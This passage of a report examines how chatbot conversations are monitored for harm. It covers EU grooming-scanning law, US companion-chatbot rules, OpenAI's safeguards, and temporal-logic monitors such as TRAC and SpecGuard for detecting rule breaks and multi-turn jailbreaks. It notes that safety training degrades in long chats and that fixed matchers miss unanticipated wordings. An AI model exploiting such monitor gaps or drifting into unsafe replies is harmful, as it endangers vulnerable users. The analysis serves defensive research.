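Supporters of detection emphasize that investigators depend on it. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, warned in March 2026 that losing it would seriously harm investigations. The agency processed 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse material from a US clearinghouse in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. That number reflects the importance of scanning in general, but it doesn't measure how many cases began with a program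 that detects grooming.

Another reply is that a model small enough to run on a phone, like MobileBERT, could check messages without sending them to a server. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) proposes training such models without collecting everyone's messages in one place, and adds differential privacy. These methods protect the people whose chats are used for training, but the trained model still has to process the chats it monitors.

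Moving the model to the phone doesn't fully answer the objection either. In 2021, a group of security researchers argued that scanning on the device amounts to bulk interception spread across every phone, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. The conversation stays private if the phone warns only the child, but if it alerts a company or the police, a false alarm can expose that conversation to strangers.

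### The position in EU law

EU privacy law restricts the scanning of messages, so providers relied on a temporary exception. The exception lapsed on April 3, 2026, after negotiators failed to agree on an extension. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning anyway, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*.

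In July, EU countries adopted a new exception that lasts until April 2028 and doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). It allows providers to scan for grooming as well as abuse images but doesn't require them to, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

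The permanent law is still under negotiation, and grooming is one of the main disputes. A program can find a known abuse image by comparing a file with a list, which is a test on a single event, but it has to interpret a conversation to find grooming. According to a German diplomatic cable from November, at least nine countries want to let providers search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval.

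During the talks on the temporary exception, Parliament proposed allowing grooming detection only after a concrete report of a case, such as one from a user. It also wanted text-scanning tools to detect suspicious patterns without being able to work out what a conversation was about, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. That condition is hard to reconcile with using a language model, which is useful here because it interprets words in context. Waiting for a report would leave most private chats unmonitored, but it would also lose much of the benefit of early warning, since somebody would have to become suspicious first.

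Ambassadors of the EU countries were due to discuss their negotiating position on December 2, 2026, before talks with Parliament scheduled for December 8. If the talks fail, the temporary exception remains in force until April 3, 2028.

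## Chatbot rules for long conversations and for user accounts

A chatbot provider has more control than a program that looks for grooming in a conversation between two other people, because the provider's own model writes half of the conversation and can change its approach in the next reply. But OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages it might give an answer that the safeguards were meant to prevent.

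The statement appeared in August 2025, after the *New York Times* reported on a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide in April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT (Edwards, 2025). According to a California Senate press release, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. A monitor could store this count as a single number, but the count alone doesn't distinguish hotline referrals from encouragement.

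OpenAI's example rule, never to give self-harm instructions, applies to single replies. History matters because the model becomes less likely to follow the rule as the conversation goes on. OpenAI also runs classifiers that block forbidden replies, but it admitted that they sometimes underestimated how severe the content was.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI has since reported that an update to GPT-5 raised compliance in replies about suicide from 77 to 91 percent. The company put the model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95 percent, so up to one such conversation in 20 could still go wrong.

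OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, which the company added in May 2026. A specially trained model writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or violence. ChatGPT can use them in a later chat to recognize risk in a request that might otherwise look harmless. They serve as a summary state, as in a monitor, except that nobody can prove they keep everything that matters. In more than 4,000 evaluations they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a model that relies on a wrong note in a later chat may have no way to notice the error.

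In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the figures are relative, an improvement of 50 percent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

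### Tests that ignore order

A chatbot may also get a high score despite failing in the ways that matter most in long conversations. Suppose two chats contain the same replies in a different order. The chatbot offers a hotline at the first mention of suicide in one chat, but only after ignoring five warnings in the other. If a test grades each reply separately and averages the grades, both chats can get the same score.

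*Mental Health AI Safety Claims Must Preserve Temporal Evidence* (Dutta and Kandala, 2026) proves in general that if a safe and an unsafe conversation look the same in a test, no scoring method can tell them apart. The two business owners with identical deposits presented the same problem. It is easier to fix here, because the evaluator has the transcript and only needs to preserve its order.

They also tried a measure that uses order on 131 recorded counseling conversations between people, 110 of which experts had rated as high quality and 21 as low quality. This measure tracked how the client's arguments against changing shifted during the session. The score that ignored order was the share of the counselor's turns that asked a question or reflected back what the client had said.

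| Measure | Low-quality conversations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Counselor's turns, order ignored | 19 of 21 | 55 of 110 |
| Change in the client's language | 7 of 21 | 13 of 110 |

The measure that ignored order found far more of the bad conversations, but it also flagged half of the good ones. Combining the two measures found no more bad conversations than that measure did alone. So the proof is sound, but this simple way of using order was not a better detector, and Dutta and Kandala didn't expect it to be. They chose the thresholds on the same conversations they tested, which tends to make both measures look more accurate than they are.

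### Reminders every three hours

Several US states regulate *companion chatbots*, which can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user, according to how long an interaction lasts. Lawmakers have mostly avoided judging what a long conversation contains. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires chatbots to remind users the operator knows are minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions" (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers users of all ages. It requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions" (New York State Senate, *Section 1702*, 2025).

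Neither law defines "continuing". Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that it is unclear how long a pause must be to reset California's clock, and Davis Polk's *California And New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* (2025) finds the same gap in New York's law. New York's announcement, as reported in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, paraphrases the triggers as "session start" and "continued companion use", which doesn't settle the question.

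If a 15-year-old in California chats on a laptop from 4:00 to 6:50 p.m., has dinner, and then chats in a new conversation on a phone from 7:20 to 9:20, when is the first reminder due?

| Meaning of "continuing" | First reminder due |
|---|---|
| Each chat is a separate interaction | Never |
| A pause of 15 minutes ends the interaction | Never |
| Only a pause of an hour ends it, and the clock runs during shorter ones | 7:00, during dinner |
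| Only time spent chatting counts, added up over the day | 7:30 |

A cautious provider can satisfy all four interpretations by storing the time of each user's last reminder, whatever the chat or device, and showing another to any active user after three hours. This requires only one timestamp per user, and the provider can always enforce it because it sends the reminder itself. Some people may be reminded earlier than the law requires, but an extra reminder has almost no downside. The provider must recognize the same user across devices, which it can do only if the user logs in.

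By mid-2026 such reminders were common. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists these intervals:

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No timed reminder | 3 hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | 3 hours | 1 hour |

Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is also worded differently from California's. It requires a reminder for every three hours "of interaction", without the word "continuing", so it fits the last interpretation in the earlier table better.

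### California's limits on children's use

California has already replaced its three-hour reminder rule for minors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which sets two default time limits for children that only a parent can change. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the act. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits "a single continuous usage session" to one hour and total daily use to two hours.

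The daily total adds up a child's time with all of the operator's companion chatbots, so pausing, switching devices or starting a new chat doesn't reset it. The session limit is still open to these workarounds, because the act's list of definitions doesn't include "session". If a one-minute break ends a session, a child can chat for an hour, wait a minute and chat for another hour. If "day" means the calendar day, the daily total also has the same midnight loophole as a daily withdrawal limit. A child who has used up the time with one operator can also move to another, just as a bank customer can take cash to a second bank.

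Providers can't avoid these questions by choosing the strictest interpretation, as they can with reminders, because counting every minute that a chat window is open would cut off a child who left it open during homework.

The act also changes which users operators must treat as children. SB 243's rules for minors applied only if the operator knew the user's age, which gave operators little reason to find out. Adam's Law requires them either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). App developers will receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system. For browsers, the state's proposed rules would accept methods such as facial age estimation but not a user's own statement of their age.

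The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1. It sets no later date for deleting the old reminder requirement, so California appears not to require break reminders for minors between those dates. In New York, lawmakers passed another bill on chatbots and minors in June 2026 and sent it to the governor, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

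### Duties that leave the test to the provider

The length of a chat is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. A user may be in danger after five minutes or spend six hours writing a harmless story. The same state laws therefore also require providers to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. California bars a companion chatbot from engaging with anyone unless its operator maintains such a protocol, which must include a referral to a crisis service.

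Here the legislature states the purpose of the rule and leaves the provider to write the exact test, so two companies could respond differently to the same conversation and both comply. The provider decides which words count as an expression of suicidal thoughts, whether a remark from last week still counts, and how sure the classifier must be. California requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation without naming any. New York requires a reasonable protocol, but Davis Polk points out that the state's law defines neither "reasonable" nor an "expression" of self-harm.

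Oregon's law comes closest to an explicit rule over an interaction history. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. The monitor needs only one bit to record that the chatbot has already made a referral. The response is harder to specify because, as Gluck notes, the law doesn't define "additional intervention." It could be a second, more urgent message or a call from a person.

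Adam's Law adds a second threshold and leaves the operator to decide when it is met. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

This flexibility lets providers improve their methods without waiting for a new law, and no legislature could list every way people express despair. But it makes compliance hard for outsiders to check. From July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. A low number will be as hard to interpret as a low count of suspicious activity reports from a bank.

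### The Tumbler Ridge account

The outcome of an earlier case had depended on the words "credible" and "imminent". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports police allegations that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, in February 2026 before taking her own life. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 during a scan for misuse, including use that might further violence.

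O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. After the automated flag, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the company should tell the police. They banned the account but didn't tell the police, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral at the time.

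So the same history met the thresholds for human review and for a ban, but not the one for a report to the police. A higher threshold for the police is reasonable, since an unjustified report can bring armed officers to an innocent person's door. But a ban, the most common serious response, also ends the record, so the provider can no longer learn from the account whether the user's plans are becoming more concrete.

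The user also had a second account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the suspect's name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary doesn't say when the user opened the second account or what she wrote there, so the letter doesn't show whether linking the accounts would have changed the outcome.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referrals. Reviewers now recognize that a user may be dangerous without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account banned in June 2025 if it were discovered today. She dated the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months" before her letter, so at least part of the change probably came before the shooting. A provider that changes such a rule can apply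 the new version to old cases if it has kept them, but the letter doesn't mention a review of earlier bans.

In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) repeated the flexible criteria and said that reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". Neither document gives the number of people the company has reported or how many of them posed no danger. Looser criteria will increase both correct and mistaken reports, and without those numbers outsiders can't judge whether the additional correct reports justify the additional mistaken ones.

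### Several accounts, one person

When a user has a second account, it is unclear whether a rule applies to the account or to the person. A bank faces a similar question when two companies have one owner. After a serious violation, OpenAI's policy is to disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The rule therefore applies to the person, but the log identifies only accounts.

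Linking accounts by a shared device or payment card would identify some returning users, but it would also link people who share a family computer, so a parent's chatbot might become cautious because of something a teenager wrote. Requiring proof of identity would make fewer mistakes, but everyone would have to give up anonymity so that the provider could recognize a few people. A user who moves to another company's chatbot starts with an empty history unless the companies share their records, which would be a much greater intrusion.

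Linking accounts also means that if OpenAI wrongly bans one, the user may lose the others too. In the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a staff member told a banned user that support can't reopen a case after the final appeal. The thread doesn't establish that the ban was wrong, but it shows why it's important to link accounts correctly the first time.

### How long a warning sign should count

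The June 2025 flag was eight months old at the time of the shooting. If OpenAI had counted only flags from the previous 90 days, as YouTube does with strikes, the flag would have expired long before, and linking the second account to it would have had no effect. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries "only for a limited time" and consulted mental health experts on how long to keep them, but its announcement doesn't specify the number of days.

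Under Adam's Law, a companion chatbot may not by default carry a child's past conversations over into new ones, except for information needed for the child's safety. But the operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years once it has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. These records are evidence for a later investigation, and the duty to keep them does not require the chatbot to use them.

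Even with the right history in hand, the provider has to decide how much it should change the reply to an innocent question. Suppose a user who mentioned suicidal thoughts a month ago now asks for help writing a will. With invented numbers:

| | Users with an earlier warning sign | All other users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| In danger now | 100 | 100 |
| In danger and ask about a will (20%) | 20 | 20 |
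| Not in danger and ask about a will (1%) | 99 | 9,999 |
| Share of those asking who are in danger | 1 in 6 | 1 in 500 |

The history makes danger more than 80 times as likely, yet five out of six people with that history are only writing a will. Refusing to help would be wrong for most of them and would teach them that being honest about a bad month has lasting consequences, but ignoring the history would be wrong for the sixth. Helping with the will and gently asking how the person is doing suits both groups, so the history should change how the chatbot answers well before it leads to a refusal.

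OpenAI tested whether the summaries make everyday chats worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This is reassuring for most people, but it is weak evidence about those who recovered from a crisis and now have a note on file. They are the people an overcautious reply would affect, and they make up a small part of everyday traffic.

### Privacy and its limits

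All of these measures require a provider to process conversations in which people may confide things they have told nobody else. Notes about past distress are sensitive even if accurate, and a user who fears a report to a parent or the police may stop asking for help.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy given "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". It treated threats to other people differently, since the user isn't the only one at risk. OpenAI also limits reviewers' access to flagged conversations, and reviewers work in secure systems and have a duty of confidentiality. Parents with linked accounts can't read their teenager's chats, and if the company detects acute distress, it gives them only the information they need. The safety summaries are narrow in scope and separate from ChatGPT's general memory.

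These limits reduce the number of people who see a conversation, but software still checks everybody's chats to find a few dangerous ones. Critics make the same objection to scanning for grooming. A chatbot provider can answer it better than a messaging service can, because its model has to process the user's messages anyway to reply. The additional intrusion comes from keeping the results, linking them across accounts and passing them on, so those steps most need published limits.

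### Keeping a relationship out of harmful stages

Some harm builds up without any threat or crisis. A user may start by asking for recipes, come to rely on the chatbot for comfort and gradually stop seeing friends. Adam's Law forbids certain replies that encourage this in children, such as simulating romantic interest, but a series of kind and permissible replies could have the same effect. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, model the relationship itself as a history with five stages:

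| Stage | The user's relationship with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| 0 | Uses it as a tool |
| 1 | Attributes thoughts and feelings to it |
| 2 | Adapts their behavior to its perceived social role |
| 3 | Has an emotional attachment that extends into daily life |
| 4 | Replaces human relationships with it |

The designer chooses the stage at which the relationship starts to count as harmful. The rule requires the user to stay below that stage for the next L turns, which is a safety property with a time limit. The chatbot can't observe the stage, so it has to infer it from cues in the messages. It keeps a probability for each stage and updates these probabilities after every turn. They are the summary state, so the system can track the relationship without rereading old chats.

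The chatbot then chooses a type of reply, such as reinforcing companionship or maintaining boundaries, in three steps:

1. It considers plans for the next few replies and assumes that it will give the most protective type of reply after that.
2. For each plan, it calculates the probability of avoiding the harmful stages under several models of how this user might react, and keeps the lowest result. A plan is admissible if that result is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the designer accepts.
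3. Among the types of reply that begin at least one admissible plan, it picks the one that leaves open the most safe and useful continuations.

With δ at 10 percent, the best plans for two types of reply might look like this:

| First reply | Chance of staying safe, typical user | Chance of staying safe, susceptible user | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces companionship | 97% | 86% | No |
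| Maintains boundaries | 98% | 93% | Yes |

The first reply would be fine for a typical user, but the chatbot doesn't know which kind of user it has, so it bases its choice on the 86 percent figure. A language model then writes the actual reply.

In simulations, planning ahead reduced harm when protective replies had only a weak effect, and it was about as useful to users as a filter that remembers earlier turns. Planning should help most in such cases, because a chatbot that can't easily reverse an attachment has to act before it forms. To plan quickly, the system uses a neural network that learns from sampled plans. The network's choices closely matched those from exact calculation.

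Because the rule includes the present turn, no plan can reach the required 90 percent if the chatbot estimates a more than 10 percent chance that a user is already in a harmful stage. Every type of reply then fails the test for the users who most need help, so the system needs a separate default, such as always giving the protective reply.

The safety bound also depends on how accurate the models of the user are. Picano and Niyato tested how well their system extracts cues from real messages, but they simulated the relationships, so nobody yet knows how often a real person moves from one stage to the next or how much a chatbot's replies contribute. The threshold is also the same for every user. An isolated person who becomes attached to a chatbot gets the same stage number whether the attachment has left them worse off or given them the only company available.

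## Conversation rules written in temporal logic

Many rules about conversations concern events and their order, which appear in the transcript, whereas a chatbot can only estimate how attached a user has become. Temporal logic can express the order of events such as a payment or a refusal exactly, but its formulas apply to yes-or-no facts, not raw text. Two systems from 2026 therefore use one component to label what happened at each step and a formula to check the order of the labels.

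Alamdari and colleagues' system, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), can use a language model to produce the labels. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed text-matching rules instead. Its system looks for *jailbreaks*, conversations in which a user gets a chatbot to give help it should refuse.

### How TRAC follows a rule

A labelling function takes the conversation so far and returns the set of propositions that are true at the current step:

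L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P

P is the set of propositions that the rules use, and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. For the rule "do not ship until payment is confirmed", P contains only "ship" and "paid", so each step has one of four labels: neither, "ship", "paid" or both.

After each step, TRAC rewrites the formula by progression. Let R stand for "no shipping until paid", in the version that doesn't require anyone to pay. Progression replaces R with

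paid or (not ship and R)

and fills in "true" or "false" for the two propositions at this step. Over four steps, this gives:

| Step | What happens | Labels | Calculation | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks about sizes | none | false or (true and R) | R | Undecided |
| 2 | The customer orders and promises to pay | none | false or (true and R) | R | Undecided |
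| 3 | The chatbot confirms the payment | paid | true or (true and R) | true | Satisfied |
| 4 | The chatbot ships the order | ship | nothing left to check | true | Satisfied |

If the chatbot had shipped at step 2, the calculation would have been "false or (false and R)", which is false, and the payment at step 3 couldn't have undone the violation. If the labelling function had wrongly labelled the customer's promise as a confirmed payment, the formula would have become true at step 2, and TRAC would have accepted a shipment that nobody had paid for.

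TRAC supports each verdict with a *witness*, a record of the text and labels of each step that changed the formula. In the table, only step 3 changed the formula, so a reviewer who doubts the verdict needs to read only that exchange.

The formula doesn't capture the sequence of events within a step. If the assistant ships an order and then confirms the payment in a single reply, both labels are true and the rule counts as satisfied. Shorter steps reduce this problem, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest that each sentence of a reply can be its own step.

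Progression can also fail to detect that a verdict is already settled. Suppose one rule requires a chatbot to always answer in English and another requires it to eventually answer in French. No conversation can satisfy both, but TRAC would return "undecided" as long as the chatbot kept answering in English. Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that such cases seldom occur in real specifications.

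### Auditing with and without a formula

The simpler alternative is to give a language model the log and the rules and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with TRAC on AI agents performing tasks in three simulated environments: a delivery puzzle with one truck and 20 packages (27 rules), a cooking game (four rules) and a science laboratory (five rules). One laboratory rule required agents to measure a substance's temperature before putting it into a box.

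Averaged over 40 runs, TRAC had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in all three environments. A small model that only supplied labels for TRAC did better than much larger models that judged the logs without TRAC. Giving the larger models worked examples and the correct label for every step didn't reliably help, which suggests that they struggled mainly with the order of events rather than with recognizing single events.

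The comparison favors TRAC in one respect, because the answer key came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. TRAC and the key therefore used the same formulas, while the judges read the rules in English. If a formula misstated its rule, a judge who understood the English correctly would have lost points. The experiment shows how well each method applies a given formula, but not whether the formulas were right.

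The accuracy of the labels varied more by environment than by model:

| Labelling model | Delivery puzzle | Cooking game | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B (small) | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

All six models tested were between 77 and 79 percent accurate on the delivery puzzle. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, so the errors may come from how the propositions were defined rather than from a lack of ability.

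### Language models as judges of long sequences

To isolate the problem of order, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs in which every step describes an animal, a shape, a color and a number. Labelling these steps is trivial, and knowledge of the world doesn't help a model guess what comes next. The models had to decide, without tools, whether a log satisfied a rule. Half of the logs did, so guessing would be right half the time.

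The simple rule was that A must happen at some point and B at some later point. The complex rule combined many such sequences in a tree with 16 branches. The researchers varied the gap between the relevant events from 1 to 1,000 steps, and in a separate test varied the number of rules from 1 to 20:

| | Small models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, growing gap | Accuracy falls from a gap of about 10 steps, to nearly chance | Accuracy stays high |
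| Complex rule, growing gap | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy falls |
| More simple rules at once | Accuracy falls notably | Much less affected |
| More complex rules at once | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

Adding more objects to each step had a similar effect. Rewriting the rule in more precise English, or adding the formula, didn't reliably help.

In the first test, the logs grew longer as the gap widened, so the results don't separate the effect of distance from that of length. Stronger models have also appeared since the experiments. But even a model that judged these logs perfectly would have to reread a long text to make a check that a formula can do with a few bits of state. A model with tools could write a short program to check the order, dividing the work as TRAC does.

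### Predicting and preventing violations

TRAC can also act before a violation. It generates several possible continuations of the conversation, runs the formula on each, and uses the share that break a rule as an estimate of the risk. In the experiments, it looked three steps ahead. When the risk exceeded a threshold, it used one of three interventions:

- **Resampling.** The agent generates five possible actions, and TRAC picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
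- **A reminder.** TRAC adds what remains of the formula to the prompt, in ordinary English.
- **Substitution.** The next action comes from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

In every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations, and the agents' task performance didn't fall significantly. The most effective intervention varied, so an operator would have to test all three on its own product.

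The shop can enforce the shipping rule without prediction by checking each action against the formula before carrying it out, and blocking any shipment that would break the rule. Prediction is more useful for a rule like the one in the cooking game that allows the agent to take the knife only if it will cut something within four steps. The time to intervene is before the agent picks up the knife, because by the fourth step there may be nothing left to cut.

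When TRAC looks several steps ahead, it assumes that no new input arrives in the meantime. This may suit an agent carrying out a plan, but it is a poor model of a conversation with a customer, whose next message often determines what the chatbot does.

### SpecGuard's forbidden patterns

In a long conversation, a user can reveal a harmful aim in one message and ask for help with it in another. SpecGuard treats each user message and its reply as one step and describes each step with 15 propositions. Six are about the user's message, for example whether it states a harmful aim. Seven are about the reply, for example whether it gives a procedure or effectively refuses. Two are about the earlier conversation.

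Ten formulas describe forbidden patterns, four within a single turn and six across two adjacent turns. One of the latter is, in simplified form:

```
eventually (harmful aim AND next (request to continue AND detailed help))
```

"Detailed help" means a reply with substantive, specific content that isn't an effective refusal. All ten patterns require some form of real help from the chatbot, so a harmful request alone never sets off an alarm. The formulas describe forbidden behavior, so a violation occurs when a formula becomes true.

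Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations from three benchmarks. They compared it with four *guard models*, language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, which judged each turn separately:

| Benchmark | Violations found | False alarm rate | F1 | Best F1 of a guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.981 | 0.759 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.942 | 0.652 |
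| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 | 0.717 |

The best guard model on the English conversations had a false alarm rate of 0.9 percent, but it missed more than half of the violations. Since the guard models never read a whole conversation, the comparison mainly shows how much judging turns separately hurts detection. SafeDream, a learned detector that follows a conversation across turns, had a reported F1 of 0.901 on SafeDialBench. That is much closer to SpecGuard's average of 0.962, although the two tests weren't identical.

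More than half of the test conversations were violations. In a real service violations would be rare, so most alarms would be false, as with bank alerts. If one conversation in 1,000 were a violation, about 97 percent of alarms would be false at the rates measured in Chinese, and 99 percent at those measured in English. Harmless conversations in a safety benchmark may differ from ordinary chats, so the false alarm rate in real use could be higher or lower.

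SpecGuard can hold a reply in a buffer and release it only if no pattern is complete. It takes about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for this use. For each alarm, it also produces a witness that names the pattern, the turns, the propositions and the pieces of text that supported them. In a test on 5,000 random sequences of labels, 995 sequences set off alarms, and a checker reproduced all 1,652 witnesses, which confirms that a witness records the actual reason for its alarm. A reviewer can then read the quoted text and decide whether the label was right.

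### Labels that carry the memory

None of SpecGuard's formulas looks back more than one turn. Li and colleagues compile each formula into an automaton, with two states for a pattern within a turn and three for a pattern across two turns. The ten automata together have 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664 possible combinations of states, so 14 bits are enough to store the current combination.

But a user may state an aim in turn 2 and return to it in turn 30. SpecGuard handles this with its two propositions about the earlier conversation. One is true if the active conversation concerns a harmful aim, and the other is true if an earlier turn established the aim that the user now refers to. To assign these labels, the system has to keep the history, decide whether an old aim is still active, and work out what a word like "that" refers to. The summary state is still large, but most of it is now in the labelling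 function.

The results also suggest that much of SpecGuard's accuracy comes from the labels rather than the formulas. With only the four patterns within a turn, its F1 was already 0.975, 0.899 and 0.877 on the three benchmarks, well above every guard model. Adding the six patterns across turns caught 25, 172 and 184 more violations, with only 1, 14 and 5 more false alarms. Those six alone scored 0.939, 0.930 and 0.859. Either set of patterns can do well alone if the labels already separate most harmful conversations from harmless ones.

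SpecGuard assigns these labels with 52 fixed text matchers, which are predictable and easy to inspect. But they catch only the wordings their writers anticipated, and the benchmark conversations weren't written to evade them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers adapt, though they expect explicit rules to help defenders more. Their proofs about the automata cover only what happens after labelling, so they don't guarantee that any label is correct.

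### What happens when labels are wrong

TRAC has a similar guarantee. Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is *sound*, meaning that "violated" and "satisfied" are always correct when it returns them. The theorem assumes a perfect labelling function. If each step independently has a probability e of a wrong label, the probability of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
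|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If the labelling function is 99 percent accurate at each step, the theorem's assumption fails in 63 percent of 100-step conversations. To keep that figure below 5 percent, the function could make only about one error in 2,000 steps. These figures assume that errors are independent. Real errors aren't, since a model that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again, so they would be concentrated in fewer conversations, with several in each.

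A wrong label doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. Under the shipping rule, its effect depends on when it occurs:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Paid" by mistake before payment | TRAC accepts any later shipment |
| Missing "paid" when payment is confirmed | TRAC reports the lawful shipment as a violation |
| "Ship" by mistake before payment | TRAC reports a violation that didn't happen |
| "Ship" by mistake after payment | None |

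*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for working out which rules are immune to which kinds of error. It covers steps that reach the monitor twice, out of order, corrupted or not at all. The shipping rule is immune to repetition, since recording a step twice doesn't change the result. A pattern that compares adjacent turns may not be. For example, one SpecGuard pattern matches detailed help in two consecutive turns about a harmful aim, so a log that records one such turn twice will match even if the help was given only once.

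A wrong label corrupts a step in the history, and for any useful safety property, corrupting a single step can change the verdict. Suppose one history complies with the rule and another has already broken it. If we replace the opening steps of the first, one at a time, with those of the second, the first history eventually breaks the rule too, so at least one replacement must have changed the verdict.

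### Resets and uncertain labels

A wrong label can leave basic TRAC stuck on "violated" or "satisfied" forever. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also offer a version that reports the verdict and then resets to the original formula. This version can count repeated violations, and one wrong label no longer ends the monitoring. They used it in their audits.

However, a reset erases what the formula had recorded. In the four-step example, the confirmed payment satisfies the rule at step 3, so the monitor resets and R applies again. When the chatbot ships at step 4, the label "paid" is absent because the payment was confirmed a step earlier, so the monitor wrongly reports a violation even though every label is correct. The shop can avoid this by defining "paid" as "payment for this order has been confirmed at some point", which stays true after confirmation. The labelling function then has to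 keep track of earlier steps, as in SpecGuard.

A reset doesn't correct a false alarm either, but it helps an auditor who wants to know how often a chatbot breaks a rule. If labelling errors cause a false violation in 1 percent of steps, a 100-step log will contain one false violation on average, and five or more only about 0.3 percent of the time. Five reported violations would therefore be good evidence of a real problem. But if a single violation matters, as when a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, an auditor can't dismiss one report just because errors are common.

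The labelling function can also return "unknown". *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes monitors that accept missing or imprecise inputs and use stated assumptions to narrow the verdict. If the labelling function can't tell whether a message confirms a payment, the verdict on a later shipment is uncertain, as with the auction payment of unknown amount. The shop could then ask a person before sending the order. If the shop also states that only its payment system can confirm a payment, a customer's message never counts as confirmation, so the uncertainty disappears.

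### Judgments hidden in propositions

A formula can look rigorous while leaving the difficult part of a rule undefined. Suppose a company writes "the chatbot never gives harmful help" as `always (not harmful_help)`. The logic is correct, but the company still has to define what counts as harmful help in the labelling function.

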